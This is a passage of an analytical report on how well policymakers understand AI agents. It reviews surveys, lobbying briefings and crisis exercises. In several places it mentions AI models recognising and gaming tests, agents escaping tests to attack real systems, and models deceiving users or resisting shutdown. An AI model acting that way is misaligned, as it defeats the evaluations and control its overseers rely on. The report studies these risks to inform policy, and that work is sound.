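The 61% figure also depends on the words "at or above". Respondents chose ranges, such as 1% to under 5%, so someone who put the risk near 1% and would accept 4% counts towards the 61%. The share who chose a higher range for the risk than for their threshold is 45%, which is not a majority even of the 56. Yet a heading in the report's appendix says "most experts" place the risk above their own threshold, and elsewhere the report says most believe the risk "right now" exceeds it, although the question was about the years to 2050.

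The 61% figure also doesn't measure alarm. It includes someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2% and would accept no more than 0.5%, but not someone who thinks it is 15% and would accept 20%. The result shows that at least 25 experienced practitioners think the United States is running a greater risk than the benefits justify. That matters politically, but it is little evidence of how well they understand the risk.

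### What they think agents can do

The clearest evidence that officials' beliefs are accurate comes from the optional cybersecurity section, which 42 people answered, most of them specialists. Of these, 95% said AI agents could already help experts with analysis, 92% said agents could find software vulnerabilities by themselves faster than experts, and 82% said agents could match human experts on specific tasks. Test results broadly support these views of agents' cybersecurity abilities, though whether agents are faster than experts depends on the software. About 90% also rated the use of AI to discover and exploit vulnerabilities a high or critical risk.

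Of the same group, 85% wanted oversight in place before AI systems reached such capabilities, although nearly all of them thought agents had already reached at least some.

The evidence on biology is thinner, since only 25 people answered that section. A third said that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, and 37% expected it to do so within two or three years. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, two months after the survey closed, implied that the risk had already risen. If Anthropic is right, the 37% expected the change too late. Other respondents stressed that designing a pathogen is much easier than growing, storing and spreading it.

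IST also asked the cybersecurity group whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. Nobody was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The largest share, 48%, said it "depends entirely on implementation". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat this as a lack of confidence, but a good engineer would give the same answer, because whether operators can stop an agent depends on its permissions, where it runs and whether anyone is monitoring it. The group was so small that each respondent accounts for more than two percentage points.

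The survey provides the least evidence about how officials view models' strategic ability. Respondents ranked testing and evaluating models first among ways of preventing a catastrophe, with 74% rating its effectiveness four or five out of five. That confidence is justified only if models do not act differently when they recognise a test. None of the report's 58 findings covers this problem. The respondents may have known about it and still thought testing was the best option available, or they may have trusted the tests too much.

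Officials were wary of the kind of agent that companies are now building. Given four combinations of generality and autonomy, only 10% would prioritize developing general-purpose, highly autonomous systems. Another 28% favored general-purpose systems with low autonomy, 28% favored narrow systems with high autonomy, and 22% favored narrow systems with low autonomy.

They were more divided over the pace of development. On a scale from speed to safety, 38% chose a balanced approach, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. In the foreword, retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, describe this balance as tilted towards caution, but in a group of 111 the gap between safety and speed is about three people. The tilt is clearer among those with strong views, since 12% strongly prioritised safety and only 2% speed. An official who understands the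 risks well could hold any of these preferences.

### What they say about their colleagues

Respondents were far more critical of the national security community than their own answers might suggest. When IST asked them to describe the most significant gap in the community's understanding of AI, the most common complaint was that it underestimates the pace of change. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Another said of colleagues, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan." Respondents also described officials only now starting conversations that specialists had held years earlier, and planning that had not caught up with AI agents.

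Many respondents also pointed to a shortage of expertise, especially among senior officials. Without people who can test an AI system, the government has to rely on what the seller says about it. Respondents feared that companies could use this dependence to shape policy in their own interest. Some thought the companies were exaggerating what their models could do, because the models "fail drastically" in national security settings.

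Others saw errors in both directions. One respondent thought that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, but underestimate how hard it is to build it into military equipment. This view is in tension with the paper's summary, which describes "near-universal agreement" that the sector underestimates the pace of progress. Jervis's work on misperception would lead one to expect such a mixture of errors.

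Respondents rated their community's readiness as inadequate. Asked for the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% named speed of response, 48% legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% coordination between government and companies. In written answers, respondents said that no framework, threshold or procedure exists for deciding how to respond to a warning about loss of control. Warnings might also be difficult to recognise. When IST asked whether reliable signs would precede an AGI-like system, 39% were confident that they would, another 5% were very confident, and 39% were sceptical.

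Respondents have sat in meetings with the people they criticise, which gives them evidence that no outside researcher has. But they were asked for the most significant gap, which presupposes that there is one. All the written questions were optional, so someone who thought that colleagues understood AI well had little reason to answer. For most of these criticisms, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that "many" or "several" people made them, but don't give a count. Language models helped to identify the themes, although members of the team then read every answer.

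The respondents were also specialists judging generalists, and someone who works on AI every day will find most colleagues slow to understand it. Their criticisms depend on their own forecasts as well. A respondent who expects AGI in 2028 will consider an official planning for 2035 complacent, while one who thinks today's models are overhyped will consider the same official gullible.

In an earlier exercise run by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), leaders from AI companies and former senior officials worked through a crisis but could not agree on who had the expertise. According to IST's *annual report 2025*, industry participants kept looking to the government side to understand the AI tools and act decisively, while the government side replied that industry had the experts and that the tools were untrustworthy.

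The respondents' criticisms of procedure deserve more trust than their criticisms of other people's understanding, because insiders are well placed to know whether an agency can test a model independently or whom it would call about a dangerous agent. Some procedures may exist that the respondents hadn't heard of, but a procedure is of little use if the people who would have to follow it don't know about it.

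A second survey suggests the same. In April 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton polled more than 100 federal decision-makers in IT and cybersecurity. According to ExecutiveBiz, 58% said their agencies had deployed or were piloting AI agents, but only 28% were highly confident their agencies could do so securely. Booz Allen sells technology services to the government, so it has an interest in such a result. Still, these officials were judging their own agencies' systems, which is easier than judging what their colleagues understand.

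A minority of respondents rejected the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence". One wrote that they are not "useful constructs to inform policy", and another wrote that the military can improve its capabilities without taking any view on when AGI will arrive. Several suspected that companies define the terms to attract investment. An official can reject these terms and still understand AI agents very well, since an agent does not have to be an AGI to break into a computer network. The objection is weaker when it is applied to planning for loss of control, because that planning depends heavily on how capable systems will be in five years.

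Another respondent thought that leaders had "focused too much on the risk" and were holding back innovation as a result. This judgement about priorities may be right about some offices. It is compatible with the complaint about readiness, because an organisation can spend a lot of time discussing a risk and still have no plan for it.

### Answers from before the July incidents

All respondents were based in the United States, so the results may not hold for officials elsewhere. The answers also date from a short period in which much changed. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, roughly halfway through the survey, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not compare answers from before and after the release. IST closed the survey on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed the first of several incidents that summer in which AI agents broke out of their tests and attacked real systems.

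Tkeshelashvili was sure that the incidents would have affected the results. The incidents would probably have raised some estimates of loss of control, and might have changed the answers about regaining control of an agent even more, because respondents would have had real cases to think about. IST describes the survey as a baseline. Asking the same people the same questions again would show how much officials learn from an incident they had previously only imagined.

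## What surveys of legislators and local officials show

AI is one subject among dozens for most legislators and local officials, while most of the national security officials IST surveyed worked on it as part of their job. Since 2021, researchers and polling firms have surveyed elected politicians and their staff several times, mostly asking whether they like AI, use it, want to regulate it or feel informed about it. No published survey of these groups appears to have tested what they know about AI agents.

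### British MPs

YouGov surveyed 108 members of parliament online between 3 and 31 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its client was Appraise, a network of AI policy and advocacy professionals. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% of the MPs felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. So at least a fifth of MPs, and almost half of the optimists, felt good about a technology whose implications they did not think they understood. Another 27% were pessimistic and 29% were unsure, as Carter reported in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?*

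The MPs distinguished between uses of AI. While 57% were comfortable with AI filtering emails for spam or fraud, 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. The government had just given existing regulators the job of regulating AI, but only 6% of the MPs thought those regulators had the skills to do it, with almost no difference between Conservative and Labour MPs, according to Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*.

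These results come from the previous parliament, and more than half of the MPs elected in July 2024 were new. Yonder surveyed 102 of the current MPs in early 2026 for the consultancy Teneo. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) presents that survey as a measure of attitudes, alongside a survey of 502 British technology professionals. Hale reports in *'The next few months and years will be pivotal'* that 64% of the professionals thought the public debate about AI was poorly informed, and that many doubted politicians understood the technology. Few of the professionals are likely to have discussed AI with an MP, so their views are weak evidence about what MPs know.

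### US local officials before and after ChatGPT

The best-designed of these surveys covers local officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) draws on random samples of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. In May and June 2022, 524 officials answered, and 504 answered the same questions a year later, after ChatGPT's release.

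Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, compared with 75% to 84% among Democrats. But when Hatz and colleagues asked about 17 possible effects of AI by 2050, from jobs to the risk of war, they found no statistically significant change in the officials' expectations for any of them. The share of officials expecting AI's overall impact by 2100 to be negative did rise, from 35% to 55%.

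ChatGPT therefore seems to have changed what officials wanted government to do more than what they thought AI would do. If they had learned a lot about AI that year, at least some of the 17 answers would probably have shifted. This is only suggestive, since each official saw only some of the questions and small changes would have been hard to detect. The two waves also surveyed different people, so they can't show whether any individual official changed their mind.

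Across both waves, 80% of officials supported stricter data privacy rules, 76% supported retraining for people at risk of losing work to automation, and 72% supported rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Universal basic income was the only proposal that a majority opposed. Most officials expected more surveillance (83%) and more misinformation (69%). Loss of control was not among the 17 effects that the survey asked about.

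The survey asked officials whether they agreed that, if they had to make decisions about AI in their position, "I would feel adequately informed to do so". Just over half disagreed (the paper gives both 52% and 54%) and 30% agreed. The survey also found that 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, and for them, spending little time on AI was a reasonable choice.

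### Where the parties divide

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff published *How New Issues Become Polarized* in January 2026, but it uses a survey they emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. They heard from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%, and staff could answer for their legislator. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to reply.

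Democrats and Republicans agreed more about AI's risks than about how to address them. Given a choice, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern rather than fairly easy to address. But 67% of Democrats wanted formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also 31 percentage points less likely to support increasing the government's own expertise in AI, which many of IST's respondents considered inadequate. Opinion on particular uses of AI split where the parties already disagreed. For police use, 51% of Democrats thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. For self-driving cars, the figures were 28% and 31%.

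Jacobson and colleagues also studied four sets of debates over laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022. One set concerned an Idaho bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. The bill at first required proof that the software was free from bias. Opponents denied that racial bias was a real problem, and the bill's Republican sponsor switched to arguing that nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. Legislators dropped the requirement on bias, kept public access to documents and passed the bill unanimously.

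In Illinois, by contrast, both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to tell applicants when AI would review their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, a bloc of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. In Colorado, a 2021 law on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on party lines, but a 2022 law restricting facial recognition won some Republican votes. Six academics had supported the facial recognition law, and organisations connected with policing were divided on it.

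These votes are poor evidence of how well legislators understood AI. Legislators split mostly over race and burdens on business, arguments that long predate AI. Commercial interests mattered too, as a trade group for bail insurers, whose business the Idaho software threatened, helped draft that state's bill. The cases also leave out failed bills, including any that party conflict blocked.

Later surveys mostly fit the same pattern. Hatz and colleagues found that Democratic and Republican local officials had similar expectations of AI but differed over policy. In a CNCT Capitol Pulse poll, 57% of congressional aides wanted a mix of federal and state regulation, with almost identical figures for both parties, according to HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*. The Institute for Family Studies, in *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State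 Hybrid* (2026), noted that the White House was then backing a federal law that would override state laws on AI.

In another Capitol Pulse poll, 96% of Democratic aides and 77% of Republican aides said that government, not private industry, should regulate AI. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reports 86% overall, but 88% among aides over 30 and 94% among younger ones, which is impossible if everyone gave an age. HillFaith doesn't give the number of respondents for either poll, so the percentages are best treated as rough.

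Forty members of the Ohio legislature responded to the Gongwer-Werth poll of 2 March 2026, which had six questions about AI. According to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*, 73% of the Democrats wanted federal regulation and 7% wanted state regulation. Among Republicans, 28% preferred federal regulation, 40% preferred state regulation, 24% were undecided and 8% wanted none. The percentages fit 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 73% is probably 11 people. Of all the respondents, 38% also did not know whether government should use AI more in its own operations.

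Some surveys have asked senior congressional staff whether they expect AI legislation to pass, rather than whether they want it. In 2023, 13% expected AI regulation that year (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2023). In November 2025, 25% thought Congress was likely to preempt state AI rules in 2026, with 38% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats holding that view (Punchbowl News and LSG, *The Canvass 2025*, 2025). By April 2026, only 11% expected a federal AI framework to pass before the end of the current Congress (Punchbowl News and LSG, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026).

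### Policymakers' own use of AI

Politicians and officials increasingly use AI to learn about the issues they decide on. The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, most often for background research on policies and issues (42%) or for writing and editing (40%). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use it daily (69% to 57%) and less likely to avoid it at work (5% to 13%). Capitol Pulse also found that Republican aides used AI more than Democratic aides, and 56% of all aides said they used it regularly or sometimes, according to HillFaith's *Hill GOPers More Likely than Dems to Use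 AI at Work*.

Regular use can teach people about a chatbot's faults. Reporters for The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and aides for an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Many aides knew chatbots sometimes invent bills that don't exist. Senator Tommy Tuberville, who talks to ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives, said it was like talking to an expert but added, "You don't know whether or not they're 100 percent correct."

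That caution may not protect them much, because participants in the persuasion experiments were poor at judging whether their partner was making things up. A senator who checks a bill number may still accept a chatbot's account of what the bill would do.

The reporters also asked about concrete rules, which provides evidence about readiness. House guidance bars staff from putting constituents' information into a chatbot, using one to make personnel decisions or letting one finalise legislation. Most people interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case of the House or Senate disciplining someone for breaking them. Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office submitted a summary of a defence amendment that still contained the chatbot's time stamp and the words "Claude responded".

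One Republican aide used AI for much more than drafting. He gave a personal Claude account years of his contacts and text messages and had it build a database of reporters, which updates itself after each conversation. Claude also runs his office's communications budget, and he said he rarely has to touch the spreadsheet. He wasn't sure what the rules allowed. His case is a small example of people gradually handing decisions over to AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office has taken more precautions. It requires staff to take AI training, bars them from using AI to produce final products such as speeches, and carries out unannounced spot checks.

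This experience doesn't necessarily teach anyone how an agent behaves when it has a payment card and works unsupervised for several hours. An aide who asks AI for a press release sees the whole result before it has any effect.

### What the questions measured

| Survey | Who answered | Closest question to a test of knowledge | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraise | 108 British MPs, May 2023 | Whether they felt they understood AI's implications | Self-rated understanding |
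| Hatz and colleagues | 1,028 US local officials, 2022 and 2023 | Whether they would feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI | Self-rated understanding |
| Jacobson and colleagues | 129 US state legislative offices, 2021–22 | How much they had heard about AI | Self-rated awareness |
| Gongwer-Werth, in Axios | 40 Ohio legislators, March 2026 | Who should regulate AI | Attitude |
| Penta, in Axios | 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, 2026 | Whether AI informs their view of a topic | Use |
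| Punchbowl News and LSG | Senior congressional staff, November 2025 | Whether Congress would pass preemption | Forecast about politics |

Self-rated understanding is weak evidence because people can only compare what they know with what they think there is to know. A councillor who thinks of AI as chatbots may feel well informed after a month of using one, while a colleague who has just learned that models can recognise when they are being tested may reasonably feel less informed than before. A survey could therefore record falling confidence in a group that was learning quickly. Answers also depend on how the question is worded, since an expert on AI agents might hesitate to say they understand the technology's implications for society.

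A comparison with online scams shows the limits of self-reported knowledge. According to *AI Security Literacy* (2026), 71% of US adults say they know how to protect themselves from scams, and 21% have lost money to one. The paper concludes that "reported knowledge is not evidence of protection". That conclusion holds because the survey did not check whether anyone could recognise a scam. The two figures don't prove that people overrate themselves, since everyone who lost money could be outside the 71% who say they know how to protect themselves.

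The state legislators' answers are hard to interpret for another reason. Before asking how much they had heard about AI, the questionnaire gave examples such as spam filters and systems that identify people in photos. Someone who had heard "a lot" in 2021 had therefore heard about a different technology from AI agents. Three later questions made respondents choose between innovation or leadership on one side and ethics or regulation on the other. Jacobson and colleagues found that this tension accounted for most of the variation in legislators' opinions, but these questions may have partly produced that result.

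Self-ratings still have some use. If half the members of a council feel uninformed, the council probably needs a briefing, however much they know. Comparing self-ratings with scores on a knowledge test would also show whether the most confident officials were the best informed.

### Questions that would test knowledge

Describing a situation and asking what could happen would work better than asking about technical terms, which some informed people don't know. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) took this approach with 960 US participants, to find out whether they recognised how generative AI can fail in particular settings. Three questions for policymakers might be:

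1. An AI agent can use a department's email and payment card. An official asks it to book a hotel room for under £200, but every suitable room costs more. What determines whether it can spend more without anyone's approval? *The limit in the request; the permissions on the agent and the card; the department's travel policy; don't know.*
2. A company reports that its new agent behaved safely in every test before release. Which further finding would weaken that evidence most? *The agent was slower than the previous one; it often recognised that it was being tested; it made mistakes in arithmetic; don't know.*
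3. In October 2025 the best AI agent completed 2.5% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard. What share did the best agent complete in November 2026? What range are you 90% sure will contain the best share a year later?

The correct answers to the three questions are the permissions, the recognised tests and 41%. The first two questions test accuracy, and the range that respondents give for the third tests calibration. Researchers would need to ask for ranges on several unrelated quantities, because one surprising result could make a whole group look badly calibrated. They could also test readiness by asking who may order an AI agent removed from the department's network, then checking the answer with the department.

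Senior congressional staff already answer forecasting questions about politics. In September 2025, 79% of those surveyed for The Canvass thought a government shutdown was likely before the end of the year, and one followed. Adding a few questions about AI agents would let researchers compare how well staff forecast AI and Congress.

### Who has not been asked

Apart from IST's survey, no published survey appears to have asked policymakers in any detail about both AI agents and loss of control. Members of the US Congress, members of the European Parliament and British civil servants seem never to have answered such questions as a group. Surveys have instead asked congressional aides about issues such as whether the government should own stakes in AI companies. In HillFaith's *Dem Aides Lead Opposition to Govt. AI Equity Stakes*, 63% opposed the idea.

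The gap is especially large for US state legislators, since the only survey of them across many states predates ChatGPT. They introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, according to a count cited by Hatz and colleagues, and 1,346 in roughly the first half of 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. The two counts may define an AI bill differently, but that can't explain all of such a large increase. *Regulating AI* (2026), which analysed reports by state AI committees, noted that little is known about what policymakers consider when they legislate on AI. Committee reports can show which arguments a group accepted, but not which members understood them.

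Elected politicians are hard to test because few answer surveys and a low score could embarrass them if it leaked. Their aides would be easier to reach, and many draft amendments and hearing questions, but aides' scores could not show how well the members who vote understand the risks.

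## What experiments, briefings and exercises show

A survey can show what policymakers believe at one moment, but not how they respond to new information. Researchers, campaigners and governments have tried to find that out by giving politicians and officials something to read, hear or act on, and watching what they did.

### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

In late 2021, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email every US state legislator, more than 7,300 offices. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages, as they report in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). Some offices got a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others got neutral information with fact sheets. A control group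 got only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each message also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics, and invited the legislator to a webinar.

The researchers then counted who clicked the links and who registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control group, engagement was 34% higher among offices that received a story and 28% higher among those that received expert information, so stories worked about as well as facts. Both figures are relative, so if 5% of the control group had engaged, a 34% increase would bring that to 6.7%. The ethical messages engaged as many offices as the economic ones, regardless of the legislator's party.

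Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. In their summary of the study, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in this, because the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most and are harder to reach.

Because the emails were randomly assigned, the difference in engagement is good evidence that their content affected how much attention they got. But an aide may have clicked on the link, skimmed the page and closed it without learning much. Schiff and Schiff write in their summary that stories "appear to help legislators get up to speed quickly", although the experiment didn't test what legislators had learned. The control group also had less reason to click, since a think tank's website is less interesting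 than a story about a false arrest.

A legislator who read the whole Williams story would have learned that facial recognition can identify the wrong person, but nothing about AI agents. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT came out. The follow-up survey by Jacobson and colleagues drew only about 21 replies for each of the six messages, too few to make up for these limits.

### From a cold email to a signature

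ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, has briefed British politicians in person since September 2024. It began with no contacts in Parliament. Its staff email politicians who have never heard of them, and keep emailing until they get a meeting. Usually two staff members attend the briefing, which lasts about 45 minutes. They explain the risk and ask the politician to sign a statement. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly, and finally to act in Parliament by asking questions, calling debates or proposing amendments.

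The statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads consider the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It distinguishes specialised AI, which brings benefits, from superintelligence, which "would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

García Martínez, who leads the briefings, advises in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because the listener will ask how, and a campaigner lacks the authority to answer convincingly. Instead, the briefer hands over the list of famous people who have given that warning and lets the politician read the names. The briefer then explains the issue in phrases that are easy to repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built", meaning that a model's abilities come from training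 and aren't written line by line. García Martínez wants politicians to understand the issue, but also warns that too much technical detail makes a pitch easy to forget.

By May 2025 García Martínez had briefed over 70 members of the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures, and one in three had signed the statement. A second account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports 140 introductory briefings by February 2026. Politicians attended 126 of them, and only staff attended the other 14. By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, the statement had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster.

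*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an analysis by lgonza on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, puts the conversion rate at about 48.5%. The rate covers only politicians who did not already support the campaign when their meeting began, and it leaves out anyone who signed by email or before the briefing started. It is therefore not the result of dividing 125 signatures by 258 meetings. If about 160 politicians had such a meeting, about 78 of them would have signed after it. Some 45 signatories, more than a third, would then have signed without a briefing first.

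The conversion rate also rose from one in three to nearly one in two within a year. The briefings may have improved, but AI was also in the news more, and García Martínez reports that the campaign began to spread by itself after the first 40 or 50 signatures, as supporters introduced colleagues and MPs found it easier to sign once people they trusted had done so. The two rates may not have been calculated on the same basis. There was also no control group of similar politicians whom ControlAI did not contact, so nobody can say how many would have come to the same view anyway.

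lgonza tries to make up for this by comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. On this count ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year with roughly three people working on it, slightly more than a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership and about twice as many as a recent campaign for a climate bill. The figure of 94 assumes that the work took 16 months. Counted from September 2024, when García Martínez says the briefings began, it took 20, and the rate falls to 75. lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, which they disclose, and they conclude that ControlAI deserves more money. They also concede that signatures are not policy. Since then more than 70 MPs and peers have asked the government to back a ban on superintelligence, and it has refused, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban,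 No 10 says no*.

The comparison is a reasonable guide to how fast ControlAI recruits supporters, but it doesn't show that they understand AI. García Martínez calls a public stance "a tangible, verifiable signal that they understand the issue". It is a better signal than politeness, since politicians rarely tell visitors that a meeting was a waste of time. But an MP can sign because of who else has signed or because voters have written in. Someone who understands how a model can mislead its testers might refuse to sign because they think binding regulation would fail.

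### What the briefers heard

The politicians' questions and objections are better evidence of understanding than their signatures. García Martínez estimated in 2025 that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, and that most of their experience came from occasionally using a chatbot, such as for help with a speech. One staffer said that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" One parliamentarian was confident that if a company built a dangerous system, its board would stop it. Some assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. Many were very surprised to hear that models can deceive their users or resist being shut down without an engineer having programmed them to.

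The belief that only a conscious or evil machine could scheme is wrong. An official who holds it will dismiss test results that show deception, on the grounds that nobody has shown the model is conscious. The belief about boards is more a mistake about companies than about technology.

These are a campaigner's recollections, and ControlAI has a reason to find politicians ignorant, because its case for more briefings depends on it. But the rest of Parliament may know less, since García Martínez at first looked for parliamentarians interested in AI, and people who agree to spend 45 minutes on a subject are probably more curious about it than those who don't. The estimate also predates most of the progress described earlier, and politicians have since had another year and a half to use better models.

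Who gives a briefing may matter as much as its content. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran four experiments on state legislators between 2016 and 2018, none about AI. In the first, 81 members of a Southern legislature were randomly assigned to get a briefing on bills to help veterans from an advocate, the same briefing from a member of the legislature's staff, or no briefing. The advocate was a disabled veteran whom many of them knew. Legislators briefed by the advocate were no more likely to sponsor the bills than those who got no briefing. The staff member's briefings raised support by about four percentage points. The other three experiments, in which lobbyists emailed legislators about funding for higher education, found no effect.

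ControlAI's very different results are not comparable, because Camp and colleagues measured how much a briefing changed support for the bill, including among legislators who would have supported it anyway, while ControlAI counts everyone who signed. The experiments suggest that legislators discount what advocates tell them, and that the same briefing on AI agents could have more effect if parliamentary staff gave it.

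### One evening at Harvard

Audiences outside politics are easier to study. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He spoke for 13 minutes, then Harvard physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies continued largely unimpeded (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

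About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. Their mean estimate rose by only six points, from about 51% to 57%, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the event's effect, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

The people who knew least moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
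|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates. Kestin and Soares interpret this as greater clarity. It could equally be worse calibration, because one evening of arguments gives a newcomer little basis for being surer about the odds of extinction. Newcomers and experts had started with similar estimates, so the event created the gap between them.

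Another weakness of the table is that Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how familiar they had been with the arguments. People who had just heard several new arguments might decide that they had known only a little before, and they would probably also have raised their estimates. That alone could produce part of the pattern. The sample was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. There was no control group, one of the researchers was the speaker, and no question had a right answer.

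The study measured persuasion, so it can't show whether anyone learned how AI systems work. Most of the politicians ControlAI met were also new to the subject. If politicians resemble the study's audience, and newcomers' views shift most after a single hour, whoever briefs them first, campaigner or company, may have a large influence.

### Crisis exercises

In a tabletop exercise, officials play people such as ministers or generals and decide what to do as a fictional crisis unfolds. The US research organisation RAND has run the most extensive series on AI. In each session, players act as a committee of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security decisions, and have two hours to recommend a response. Girven, one of the organisers, counted 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. That works out at about 13 players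 a session. They were policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had to respond to the development of an "AGI", which in turn depended on what they meant by the term. Those who thought that the first country to build one would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to cut short its usual procedures. In a real crisis committee, differing definitions of AGI could determine whether the president is advised to be patient or to take emergency action, and the members might not notice that they mean different things.

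A questionnaire would not have produced this evidence about readiness. The evidence is consistent with the Institute for Security and Technology's earlier exercise, in which there was confusion over who had the expertise.

European governments have taken part in similar exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, held by RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. The organisers based the scenarios on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which the officials' governments had helped to commission. The officials therefore had to act on an assessment that few people of their rank would otherwise have read closely.

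Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered five futures for 2030, according to Cass-Beggs and da Mota in *AI National Security Scenarios*. In the mildest, AI stopped improving. In another, AI was powerful and mostly controllable but had made society fragile, as people handed over more and more decisions to it. The last three involved superintelligence: several rival systems under human control, a single system controlled by one group, and one that nobody could control.

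The workshop's main conclusion was that governments should prepare for all five scenarios, including superintelligence within five years. That is sensible advice but weak evidence of what the officials thought. The organisers chose the scenarios to bring out neglected risks and sent participants a background paper beforehand, and three of the five scenarios included a superintelligence from the start. The published summary also combines the discussion with the organisers' own interpretation, and doesn't necessarily reflect the views of everyone present.

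All crisis exercises depend to some degree on their designers' choices about what the AI system does, how quickly the crisis grows and which warning signs players see. If a fictional agent escapes in the first ten minutes, the players' alarm shows only that they followed the story. Nobody can learn from the exercise how likely a real escape is. Players also know that nobody will lose an election or a war because of what they decide, so they may be bolder than a real cabinet.

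The people who would make the decisions in a real crisis often don't take part in wargames. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* points out that generals and members of the National Security Council rarely have a day to spare for a game at a think tank, and that it is not always clear who paid for the game. When a deputy plays the minister, much of what the deputy learns may never reach the minister.

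Still, an exercise can expose a gap people had not known about, such as two departments that each believe the other can order an agent off a network. It is also useful if it leads to preparation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), written after a series of games about AI and biological weapons, sets out new capabilities, including earlier warning of outbreaks, and playbooks for using them. These can make the government readier only if it adopts them.

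### A trial that could show learning

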